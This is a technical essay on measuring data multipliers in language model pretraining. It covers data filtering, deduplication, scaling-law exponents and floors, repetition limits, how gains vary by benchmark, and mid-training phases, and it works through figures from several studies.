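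One way to divide a joint gain between data and algorithms, described in a project proposal on the funding site Manifund, is to train all four combinations of old and new data with old and new algorithms, then calculate Shapley values. These average each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. Suppose that Patel and Han's separate multipliers are both measured from the 2019 data and recipe. The new data then multiplies effective compute by 12.0 if it comes before the new recipe, but by only 15 / 3.7 ≈ 4.1 for a developer who already has the 2025 recipe. The data's share is the geometric mean of the two, √(12.0 × 4.1) ≈ 7.0. The same calculation gives the recipe about 2.1, and the two shares multiply to 15.

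### Filters and open corpora at larger budgets

The Apple researchers used budgets up to 600 times as large as Patel and Han's and measured the effect of filtering alone. They started from two large pools of web text, one from the DCLM project and one from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. DCLM's filter is a classifier trained to recognise text that resembles Reddit explanations and instruction-style answers. The researchers' own method, BETR, ranks documents by their similarity to example questions from benchmarks. The table gives multipliers relative to the unfiltered pool, averaged over ten benchmarks.

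| Filter | DCLM pool | Nemotron-CC pool |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia's high-quality selection | – | 1.7 |
| BETR, aimed at other benchmarks | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| BETR, aimed at the tested benchmarks | 4.7 | 4.7 |

DCLM's classifier gains less on Nemotron-CC, probably because that pool is better to begin with. Nvidia had already deduplicated it more thoroughly and added 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text. The same filter can therefore have quite different multipliers depending on what data the developer was using before. The figures near 3 are a safer guide to general improvement than 4.7, because the researchers chose the text behind them without reference to the tested benchmarks. BETR's advantage over DCLM's filter is 2.1 in the paper's abstract but 1.8 in the main text. The table supports 1.8 (4.7 / 2.6).

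The open-sci-ref comparison covers more corpora but doesn't include multipliers. The 2026 update covers nine corpora, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. In the largest runs, at about 10²² FLOP each, average accuracy over 11 benchmarks was 0.67 with Nemotron-CC-HQ, 0.64 with DCLM and 0.60 with FineWeb-Edu. Nvidia found the same ranking with larger models. Most of the seven-point gap between Nemotron-CC-HQ and FineWeb-Edu comes from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The average gap on the other nine is about two points.

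In the 2025 version, Nezhurina and colleagues reported a score of 0.57 for the DCLM model, with the same corpus, model size and number of tokens. Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead over DCLM shrank from nine points to three between versions. Something other than the choice of corpus must have caused most of that change, so a gap of a few points between corpora from a single set of runs is weak evidence.

The Nemotron-CC-HQ model from the same project roughly matches SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from another developer that used 11 times as much compute. This ratio is not a data multiplier, because the models differ in recipe and tokenizer as well as data. SmolLM2 was also trained on about 6,500 tokens per parameter, far beyond the compute-optimal ratio, where additional tokens help much less. Nezhurina and colleagues say that this is not a controlled comparison.

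### Charging for the cost of curation

Preparing better data takes compute too, and most published multipliers leave it out. A net multiplier adds it to the denominator:

net multiplier = compute needed on the old corpus / (compute needed on the new corpus + compute spent on curation)

In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) did this calculation for deduplication, using energy instead of FLOP. They started with RoBERTa, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, and trained it further on manufacturing text from FineWeb. One version used about 21 million documents. For the other, they removed near-copies and then documents with very similar meanings, which left about 4.5 million.

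Both versions trained for 17,500 steps. On FabNER, a test of identifying technical terms in manufacturing abstracts, the deduplicated version reached the other's final score at about step 11,308, or 35% sooner. The full run used about 102,200 watt-hours, and a run of 11,308 steps would use about 66,000. Deduplication used another 2,606 watt-hours, which reduces the energy saving to 32.8%. The data multiplier is therefore 1.55 without the energy used for deduplication and 1.49 with it.

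Deduplication added little to the total compute here because the training run was so long. If the run had been a fourteenth as long, with the same corpus and the same 35% saving in steps, deduplication would have taken as much compute as it saved. But a developer who trains many models on one corpus needs to deduplicate it only once. Armingaud and Besançon also tried deduplicating smaller chunks of text and pruning the corpus further, but neither improved the results.

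The 35% figure is uncertain. In the main results, the two finished models scored 84.00 and 83.88 on FabNER, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds. When two curves end that close together, a little noise can move the crossing point by thousands of steps.

### Comparing unfinished runs

The ManufactuBERT result also illustrates how a multiplier can partly reflect the learning-rate schedule when one corpus's scores come from finished runs and the other's from mid-run checkpoints. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and scores tend to improve as they do. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run tends to score worse than a shorter run planned to end at that point.

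In ManufactuBERT, the learning rate fell linearly after a short warm-up, so at step 11,308 it was still about 38% of its peak. The deduplicated model was scored at that step, partway through its run, while the model it was compared with had finished training. A deduplicated run planned to end at step 11,308 would probably have done better, so in this respect the measured saving is more likely to be too low than too high. Comparing a finished run on the new corpus with an unfinished baseline run would instead make the new corpus look better than it was.

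The Apple researchers avoided the problem by using only the final checkpoint of each run when they fitted accuracy, but this requires a separate run for every point. The open-sci-ref recipe allows a method that needs less compute, because it keeps the learning rate constant from the end of the warm-up until the last 20% of training. Researchers can take a checkpoint from the constant phase and lower the rate from there to get a finished shorter run without starting again.

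Anthropic's old plan to measure effective compute during training would have had the same problem, because a model performs worse while its learning rate is still high than it will once the rate is lowered.

### Test questions in the training text

A web corpus can contain benchmark questions and their answers. A model trained on it may score well because it has memorized them, which would inflate the corpus's multiplier. Quality filters could make this worse, because the pages they select often look like exam questions or worked explanations.

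To guard against leaked test questions, the Apple researchers searched the DCLM pool for runs of 8 to 13 words that also appeared in the test questions. They cut out each match with up to 200 characters on either side and discarded documents that needed more than ten cuts. In a check with 7-billion-parameter models, this lowered the average score from 62.5 to 62.3, a drop within the variation between seeds. Aiming BETR at the test questions instead of the separate training questions also made almost no difference (62.4 against 62.3). Leaked questions therefore probably explain little of BETR's gain on this pool.

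They did not clean Nemotron-CC in this way, because matching exact words can't find a question that a model has rephrased. The multipliers for that pool could therefore partly reflect leaked questions. Even a small leak would matter, because one extra point looks like 1.8 times as much compute at the rate the 7-billion-parameter models improved with more tokens.

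## Does a data multiplier stay the same as models grow?

A data multiplier usually changes as models grow. It stays constant only if loss falls at the same rate and towards the same minimum for both training corpora as compute increases. In the largest public study of the question, changing the data altered both the rate and the minimum, and the best dataset at one compute budget was not always the best at another. A strict filter can also stop helping when it leaves so little text that the developer has to train on the same documents many times.

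### How exponents change the multiplier

Suppose that a developer picks the best model size and token count for every budget. Loss on a fixed test text then follows a power law in compute alone, with one curve for each corpus:

L_old(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

L_new(C) = E + b × C^(−β)

E is the floor, which for now is the same for both corpora, and a and b set the height of each curve. Here α is the compute exponent of the old corpus and β that of the new one. (In the Chinchilla formula, the same letters stood for the exponents of model size and token count.)

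A run of C FLOP on the new corpus reaches a loss of E + b × C^(−β). A run on the old corpus reaches the same loss with C_old FLOP, where

a × C_old^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

m(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If α = β, the last factor equals 1 and the multiplier is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, the multiplier grows with compute. If β is smaller, the multiplier shrinks and eventually drops below 1.

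If α = 0.05, suppose the multiplier is 10 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to the 12.0 that Patel and Han measured at that budget. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses ten million times as much compute. With β = 0.045, the exponent β/α − 1 is −0.1, so the multiplier is scaled by (10⁷)^(−0.1), or about 0.2, and falls to about 2. With β = 0.055, it grows by a factor of about 5, to about 50.

| Compute (FLOP) | β = 0.045 | β = 0.050 | β = 0.055 |
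|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10²² | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10²⁴ | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 10 | 50 |

These three cases would be hard to tell apart in a plot of loss. Ten times as much compute removes 9.8% of the avoidable loss in the first case, 10.9% in the second and 11.9% in the third.

How much the multiplier changes depends on the ratio of the exponents, not their difference. The refitted Chinchilla constants imply a compute exponent of about 0.18. With α at that value, a gap of 0.005 between the exponents would move the multiplier from 10 to only about 6 or 16 at 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the sign of the gap.

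Research on model architectures gives some idea of how much real multipliers change with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* compares a standard transformer with a design that adds layers during training. The new design had a multiplier of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and the researchers project 2.7 at 10²⁵. An exponent only about 5% larger would produce that growth. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM architecture rises much faster, from about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 28 at 10¹⁷. Forethought calls such gains "scale-dependent" and points out that testing at one scale is enough only if you already know that a gain is scale-independent.

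### When the floors differ

The formula for m(C) assumes that both curves level off at the same loss, but they may not. A model that has trained on no mathematics will predict a mathematics textbook badly, no matter how much other text it trains on.

Suppose the old corpus follows the refitted Chinchilla formula, and the new corpus has the same curve with a loss floor 0.05 lower. The new corpus has a multiplier of about 1.8 at 10²¹ FLOP, 11 at 10²⁴ and 8,000 at 10²⁶. At about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, loss on the new corpus reaches the old corpus's floor. Beyond that point, no amount of compute on the old corpus can match the new corpus's loss, so the multiplier is undefined.

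The model's lead in loss is the same 0.05 at every budget, but it no longer converts into a compute multiplier. If the new corpus has the higher loss floor instead, the multiplier stays defined but falls towards zero as the budget grows.

### What QualityPajama found

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how changes to the data affect each constant in the scaling law. The researchers built 23 datasets, called QualityPajama, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made 14 by filtering and deduplicating the text, and the other nine contain text that a model rewrote, sometimes mixed with natural text. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured loss on held-out web pages and on other kinds of English text. Each run used every token only once, so repetition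 can't explain the results.

All five constants changed with the data, but they didn't move steadily in one direction as the cleaning improved. The model-size exponent rose when the researchers removed offensive pages, fell when they removed garbled ones, and rose again when they removed duplicates.

Larger exponents also tended to come with larger coefficients. Among the filtered datasets, the rank correlation between the two was 0.88 for the model-size term and 0.96 for the token term. A curve that falls steeply therefore tends to start high, so curves for different datasets often cross. Ardalani and colleagues conclude that small experiments can lead to choosing the wrong dataset for a large run.

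The fitted compute exponents range from 0.10 to 0.13 across the five datasets plotted together, so the 10% gap in the worked example is a realistic size.

Their most striking multipliers are for deduplication. They report a 100-fold gain in compute efficiency from removing exact duplicates, which cut the data to 83% of its original size, and a 300-fold gain from their most aggressive removal of near-duplicates. By comparison, Armingaud and Besançon measured a multiplier of about 1.5.

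These figures come from curves that extend far beyond the experiments, in which no run used more than about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND formula. With the constants printed for the data just before and just after exact deduplication, the multiplier is roughly 13 at 10²¹ FLOP and reaches 100 only near 10²⁷ FLOP. Both numbers are approximate because the printed constants are rounded.

This rise comes from the fitted floor, which is 0.05 after deduplication and 0.50 before. With equal floors, the multiplier would shrink at the same rate as in the first column of the table above, because the compute exponent is lower after deduplication (about 0.107) than before (0.119).

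The floor is also the constant these experiments estimate least reliably. In theory, it should be about the entropy of the test text (how unpredictable the text is) plus a term for how much the test text differs from the training text, and that sum can't be close to zero. Yet the standard fit gave a floor below 0.1 for 59% of 299 combinations of training and test data. When Ardalani and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the floor towards a theoretical estimate, the share fell to 3.3%, but the shifts in exponents and coefficients remained. The evidence that data changes the shape of the curve is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a multiplier of 100 or 300.

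The Apple study found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter with every filter. Another QualityPajama result seems to conflict with this, because the best ratio differs between datasets by a factor of up to 182 at the compute used to train Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. That training run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the factor of 182 is another extrapolation, whereas the Apple ratio comes from budgets the researchers tested.

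A small piece of evidence from outside language also suggests that composition can change scaling. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports on models of particle collisions. Pretraining on one common type of jet (a spray of particles from a collision) lowered the loss but hardly changed the best split of compute between model and data. Adding jets from the decay of hypothetical particles shifted the split toward data, and the best dataset size went from growing roughly as C^0.48, where C is compute, to growing as C^0.78.

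### When filtered text runs out

A filter's multiplier can also fall because the filter leaves too little text. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues introduced the idea that the right filter depends on compute. They studied models that match images with captions, and found that a filter that kept a tenth of the data helped in short runs but hurt in runs that repeated each remaining example more than about 30 times.

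In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took this to its limit for language models by asking which dataset gives the lowest loss when compute is unlimited. They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they applied five standard filters to a random pool of 670 million tokens, which kept the relative sizes of the datasets realistic. The last column of the table shows how many times a run of 10 billion tokens would go through each dataset.

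| Dataset | Share kept | Tokens | Passes in a 10-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Pages with common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| Pages without much internal repetition | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| Pages classified as English | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb (these three filters and others) | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million | 711 |

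In a short run, the filtered text is better because the model learns more from each token. In a long run, the model has already learned most of what the small dataset offers. Further passes add little, and eventually the model memorizes the documents and its loss on other text rises, so the limited supply of text restricts how low that loss can go. The unfiltered pool is worse on average but contains far more distinct pages.

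Mohri and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, tuning the number of steps and the weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so discourages memorizing. They measured average loss on three reference corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic educational texts. Models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered datasets once training was long enough. Larger models reached this point sooner. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

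At 15 million parameters, models trained on the pool never caught up with those trained on four of the five filtered datasets, and the trends did not suggest that they would. These small models also repeated their data, so repetition is only part of the explanation. The other part is probably limited capacity, since a small model that learns to predict spam has less room to learn everything else.

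Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks with separate inputs. Let r be the model's rank, a measure of its capacity. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ measure how much each independent part of the combined problem contributes. The lowest avoidable error is then:

avoidable error = σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ

A model whose rank r is below ρ has to leave out the parts that contribute least to the total, which may include useful ones. Once r reaches ρ, the model can fit everything and the junk does no harm.

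They also deliberately added junk to the pool, including other web pages with their words in random order. Adding these scrambled pages made the 15-million-parameter model worse. At 330 million parameters, every amount they tried except the largest, which was eight times the size of the pool, improved on the plain pool after about 11 billion training tokens. Scrambled pages still show which words occur together, and a large enough model can apparently use that.

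Because 14 million tokens is very little for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb subset contained. The unfiltered pool still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

### The projection to 10³⁰ FLOP

The crossover comes at a larger compute budget when the pool is larger. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool beat the best RefinedWeb result after about one pass when the pool had 670 million tokens, three passes when it had 2 billion, and ten passes when it had 10 billion. The compute required rose from about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues found no crossover for the largest pool when the model had 80 million parameters.

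They extended the trend to the DCLM project's pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. Under both assumptions, the crossover with RefinedWeb was near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they cite for frontier pretraining.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the two results describe very different training runs and both fits use the same small experiments. By the 6ND formula, 600 tokens per parameter at 10³⁰ FLOP means a model of about 17 trillion parameters and some 42 passes over the pool, while four passes means about 170 trillion parameters. The full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest one tested. Each experiment took at most three days on eight chips, so none can have used much more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The direction of the trend is believable, but I would not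 rely on the exponent in 10³⁰.

 The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way.

It also covers only standard dense transformers trained without synthetic data. Mohri and colleagues expect that synthetic text could raise the crossover by adding to the supply of good tokens.

A fixed filter's multiplier shrinks towards 1 as the compute budget approaches the crossover, and is less than 1 beyond it. A developer can keep the multiplier from falling below 1 by loosening the filter as the budget grows. The gain from filtering then fades, but filtering never makes the model worse.

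### Ten passes over filtered text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, seem at first to contradict this. They found that up to ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better benchmark scores than one pass over RefinedWeb, a superset ten times as large. The result held across compute budgets spanning more than one order of magnitude.

The effect of repeating text depended on the weight decay. In the largest runs, one pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550 on an average of 22 tasks. Ten passes over a tenth as much text scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. With the higher weight decay, repetition still lowered the score, but not enough to cancel the advantage of the better text.

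| | Fang and colleagues | Mohri and colleagues, pool-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Larger corpus | RefinedWeb | Unfiltered Common Crawl |
| Filtered subset | DCLM-Baseline, 10% of it | RefinedWeb, 13% of it |
| Largest run | 1.9 × 10²² FLOP | At most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Passes over the larger corpus | One | One to more than 100 |
| Measure | 22 benchmark tasks | Loss on three reference corpora |
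| Better corpus | Filtered | Unfiltered, after enough training |

Mohri and colleagues describe Fang and colleagues' earlier result as belonging to a low-compute regime, but its largest run used about ten times as much compute as any of theirs. The two studies differ in how much compute they used relative to the supply of text. Fang and colleagues' largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained once on 252 billion tokens of the larger corpus, or 20 tokens per parameter. The closest case in Mohri and colleagues' study is the 1-billion-parameter model with a pool of 10 billion tokens. The unfiltered text needed ten passes to outperform the filtered text in that case, so the filtered text would probably have done better there too after one pass.

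Fang and colleagues write that if data is much scarcer than compute, the ranking of DCLM-Baseline and RefinedWeb will probably reverse, with many passes over DCLM-Baseline doing worse than a couple of passes over RefinedWeb.

Today's largest runs are near the limit of what they tested, at least for a filter this strict. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 41 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 passes over the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. A filter as loose as RefinedWeb would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the full pool, so the same run would need little more than one pass. Developers also have books, code, licensed text and synthetic data, so their real supply is larger.

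*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law for training when fresh text and compute are both limited. The law discounts tokens that a developer derives from existing text, and the fitted discount gets larger with scale. A multiplier measured in a small run with plenty of fresh text will not reflect this effect.

### Deduplication at larger scale

The supply of text affects deduplication differently, because larger crawls contain more copies. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files.

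A small random sample contains much less of this duplication, since it rarely includes two copies of the same document. When Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on such a sample, the average score was 44.4. Models trained on a sample of the same size that preserved the full corpus's pattern of duplicates averaged 34.1. An experiment on a small random sample can therefore greatly understate the benefit of removing copies from the full corpus.

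Deduplicating the whole corpus before sampling was not the best policy either. It gave 41.7, probably because pages with many copies tend to be better than average and deduplication made them rarer in the sample. 12-billion-parameter models trained on the deduplicated corpus scored 1.7 points lower than those trained on the original after one pass, and 0.5 points higher after ten. The half-point gain is small, but it fits the researchers' view that deduplication matters more as repetition increases.

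What counts as a duplicate may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact copies as models become more capable. The same corpus could therefore be more redundant for a large model than for a small one.

### A multiplier from using the same data twice

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured a related gain at much larger budgets. They trained five models and let each one retrieve passages from its own training datasets while answering questions. Retrieval leaves the training data unchanged, so the result is not strictly a data multiplier, but the calculation is the same. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the models' MMLU scores without retrieval and used it to convert the gain from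 retrieval into training compute.

The multiplier averaged 4.86. As models grew, it first rose from 5.28 to 7.17, then fell to 2.88 for the largest model. The researchers take the initial rise as a sign that retrieval works better with a better base model.

That rise may come from the curve fit. The second model scored higher without retrieval than the fitted curve predicts, and the largest scored lower. The published multipliers divide by the compute each model used. The last column below divides instead by the compute at which the fitted curve gives the plain model's score, so both scores are on the same curve.

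| Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, plain | MMLU, with retrieval | Published multiplier | Both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 | 3.9 |

With this second method, the early rise disappears and the decline nearly stops at about 4. Both methods show a smaller gain for the largest model than for the smallest, but they would lead to quite different forecasts for a model ten times larger. The largest model's multiplier also relies on extrapolation, because a plain model would need about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match its score with retrieval, nearly three times the compute of any plain model in the study.

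## Does the answer change with the capability being tested?

Yes, the answer changes with the capability, often by a large factor. The same change of data can reduce the compute needed for one task and increase it for another, so its data multiplier depends on which tasks the developer tests and how it weights them. In one family of open models, a short final phase of selected data raised school mathematics scores by more than general training did, even when there was eight times as much general training. On a test of common sense, 2.3 times as much general training helped more than the selected data.

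### One mixture, two multipliers

With a fixed budget, a developer can only add code to the training data by leaving something else out, so the model might see more programs and fewer pages about history. In this invented example, the middle columns show the training compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on each test.

| Test | Old mixture | Mixture with more code | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
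| Programming | 10²¹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 |
| History | 10²¹ FLOP | 1.43 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.7 |

To get a single figure, the developer has to average the two. Multipliers are ratios, so the natural choice is a weighted geometric mean, in which a fivefold gain and a fivefold loss cancel out. With a weight of w on programming:

overall multiplier = 5^w × 0.7^(1−w)

For the same models, this gives 1.9 with equal weights, 3.4 with 80% of the weight on programming, and 1.04 with 20%. If programming has less than about 18% of the weight, the new mixture counts as worse than the old one.

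Researchers often set these weights without meaning to. If they average the benchmark scores first and then convert the average into compute, they give more weight to tests whose scores rise quickly with compute. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points in programming and 4 in history. An equal average of the scores then gives programming a weight of 10/14, and the overall multiplier is 2.9 instead of 1.9. Anthropic's old method, which tracked performance on a weighted set of datasets, depended on the choice of weights in the same way.

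Real mixtures can also improve some abilities while making others worse. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the research institute Ai2, describes how Ai2 chose the share of each topic in its web text to minimise average loss on the correct answers to a suite of tasks. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen mixture, which had much more science and software, lowered this loss by an average of 0.056 bits per byte compared with the natural shares. The largest improvement was 0.209, but 13 of the 54 tasks got worse, by up to 0.035. When Ai2 optimised for question answering, mathematics or code instead, the resulting mixtures favoured those abilities.

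A corpus can also look poor because the tests don't cover what it contains. This may be why the Pile did worse than OpenWebText on OLMES in the data-swap experiment on corpora from 2019 to 2025. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, code, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. The researchers think that little of this text helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. That is plausible, but they didn't test coding or specialist knowledge, which could confirm it. They also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, because OpenWebText is much smaller.

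### Equal loss, different scores

Loss on general text could be used to compare models without choosing tasks if models with the same loss also did equally well on tasks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line* by comparing more than 6,000 checkpoints that differed in training corpus, tokenizer, architecture, model size and optimizer settings. For each task, they measured the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question.

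Among models trained on one corpus, the two losses followed a single curve:

L_task ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that training on that corpus can reach, and K and κ set the height and bend of the curve. The curve changed clearly with the corpus, but hardly at all with model size, optimizer settings, or even a switch from the transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture.

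This makes gains from data harder to measure than gains from architecture. If a new architecture lowers text loss as much as doubling compute would, it will probably improve task results by about as much as doubling would, but we can't assume the same of a new corpus.

The table shows three of their models. Each has 417 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Lower is better in every column.

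| Training corpus | Average loss, five text corpora | Average loss, five tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

Measured by average text loss, switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu has a data multiplier of 1, since the two models reached the same loss with the same compute. The multiplier is above 1 when measured by loss on MMLU and slightly below 1 when measured by loss on HellaSwag.

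Each average depends heavily on one component. MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap in task loss between FineWeb-Edu and C4, and it is an erratic measure at this scale. A slightly smaller FineWeb-Edu model, with 365 million parameters, had an MMLU loss of 3.52, compared with 2.24 for the larger model, while its losses on the other four tasks were at most 0.13 higher. The Pile model's low text loss comes from the Pile itself, which is one of the five text corpora. On the other four, it has the highest average loss of the three models.

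### How a filter can raise both scores and loss

Choosing better text for the loss measurement doesn't solve the problem either. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) studied a common quality filter. A classifier learns to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps the pages the classifier scores highest. They trained 350-million-parameter models on differently filtered versions of a 32-trillion-token web corpus, each large enough to train on without repetition.

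With most trusted sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, but loss on the trusted documents usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the trusted documents worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. The same filter can therefore have a multiplier above 1 on ARC-Easy and below 1 on the trusted documents it was meant to match.

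The explanation lies in how the classifier ranks pages. An ideal classifier puts them in order of this ratio:

p_trusted(x) / p_web(x)

The fraction divides how likely page x is to appear in the trusted set by how likely it is to appear on the ordinary web. Suppose page A is four times as likely as page B to appear in the trusted set, but forty times as likely to appear on the web. The filter then ranks B higher, although A is more typical of the trusted documents. Strict filtering therefore selects pages for being unlike the web as well as for resembling the trusted set.

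Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting the documents in KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group. The highest-scoring documents were also more like ARC-Easy. In effect, the filter favored the part of the trusted set that helps with the benchmark over the rest.

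This doesn't always help. When the trusted set was OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, the strictest filtering lowered ARC-Easy accuracy too. The researchers suggest the selected text had become too specialised.

### When a small share teaches almost nothing

All these examples involve fairly gradual changes, but changing the mixture can also have an abrupt effect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, created biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. They mixed these biographies into FineWeb-Edu in different proportions, trained models on each mixture and asked the models to complete sentences about each person.

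The first models had 70 million parameters and trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies stayed near zero up to a 30% share, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The jumps also appear in loss, so they aren't a side effect of marking answers as either right or wrong.

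Longer training hardly helped the 70-million-parameter model when biographies made up 20% of its data. It had still learned almost none of them after 512 billion tokens, even though it had seen each one about 3,000 times. It had used 16 times as much compute as the models that began to learn at shares above 30%. For a model of this size, the larger share of biographies therefore multiplies effective compute by more than 16 on this task. The multiplier would be smaller if the developer could also choose a larger model, because larger models need a smaller share.

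Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a choice about how to use limited capacity. Let r be the share of biographies, M the model's capacity, and p how often each fact appears within the biographies. Assume that loss on web text follows C + A × M^(−α). Using one more unit of capacity on facts lowers the total loss by r × p. Using it on web text lowers the total loss by this much:

(1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1)

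An ideal model learns the facts only when r × p is larger. If r is small, the threshold share is roughly proportional to

1 / (p × M^(α+1))

The theory resembles a result Mohri and colleagues proved for a linear model, which leaves out whatever contributes least when it has too little capacity.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues varied how often different facts appeared. A fit to the web loss gave α ≈ 0.283, so the threshold frequency should fall with model size M as M^(−1.283). They measured an exponent of −1.152. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often.

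The formula implies that if a dataset is too large for its share of the mixture, a developer can teach the model more facts by removing some of them, because each remaining fact then appears more often. When Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model, keeping just over half the biographies raised accuracy on the full set from near zero to about 40%. With 62.5% of the biographies kept, accuracy was still near zero.

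Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a real corpus probably wouldn't produce such a clean jump, because it contains many kinds of facts, each with its own threshold. An average score could rise smoothly even though the model learns individual facts abruptly. The researchers did find signs of the pattern in three existing model families, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Larger models in each family could generally answer questions about less popular Wikipedia topics, and the popularity threshold fell roughly as a power law in model size.

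### A short final phase of selected data

The data mixture can also change during a run. Many developers finish pretraining (the main training run on general text) with a short phase on carefully chosen data, often called mid-training, while they lower the learning rate to zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the gains from this phase for Ai2's previous generation of models.

Ai2 trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then on 50 billion tokens of filtered web pages, instructions, academic papers, encyclopedia articles and mathematics. By the 6ND formula, the second phase took about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.25% of the compute used in the first. Ai2 ran the second phase three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting models, so the three runs together took just under 4%.

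The larger models in the same family show roughly how much general pretraining would have produced the same gains. The 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models had used about 2.3 and 8 times as much compute, before their final phases, as the 7-billion one.

| Benchmark | 7B, before final phase | 7B, after final phase | 13B, before (2.3x compute) | 32B, before (8x compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
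| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24.1 | 67.5 | 37.3 | 56.2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 40.7 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 57.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.8 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 72.9 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 82.4 |

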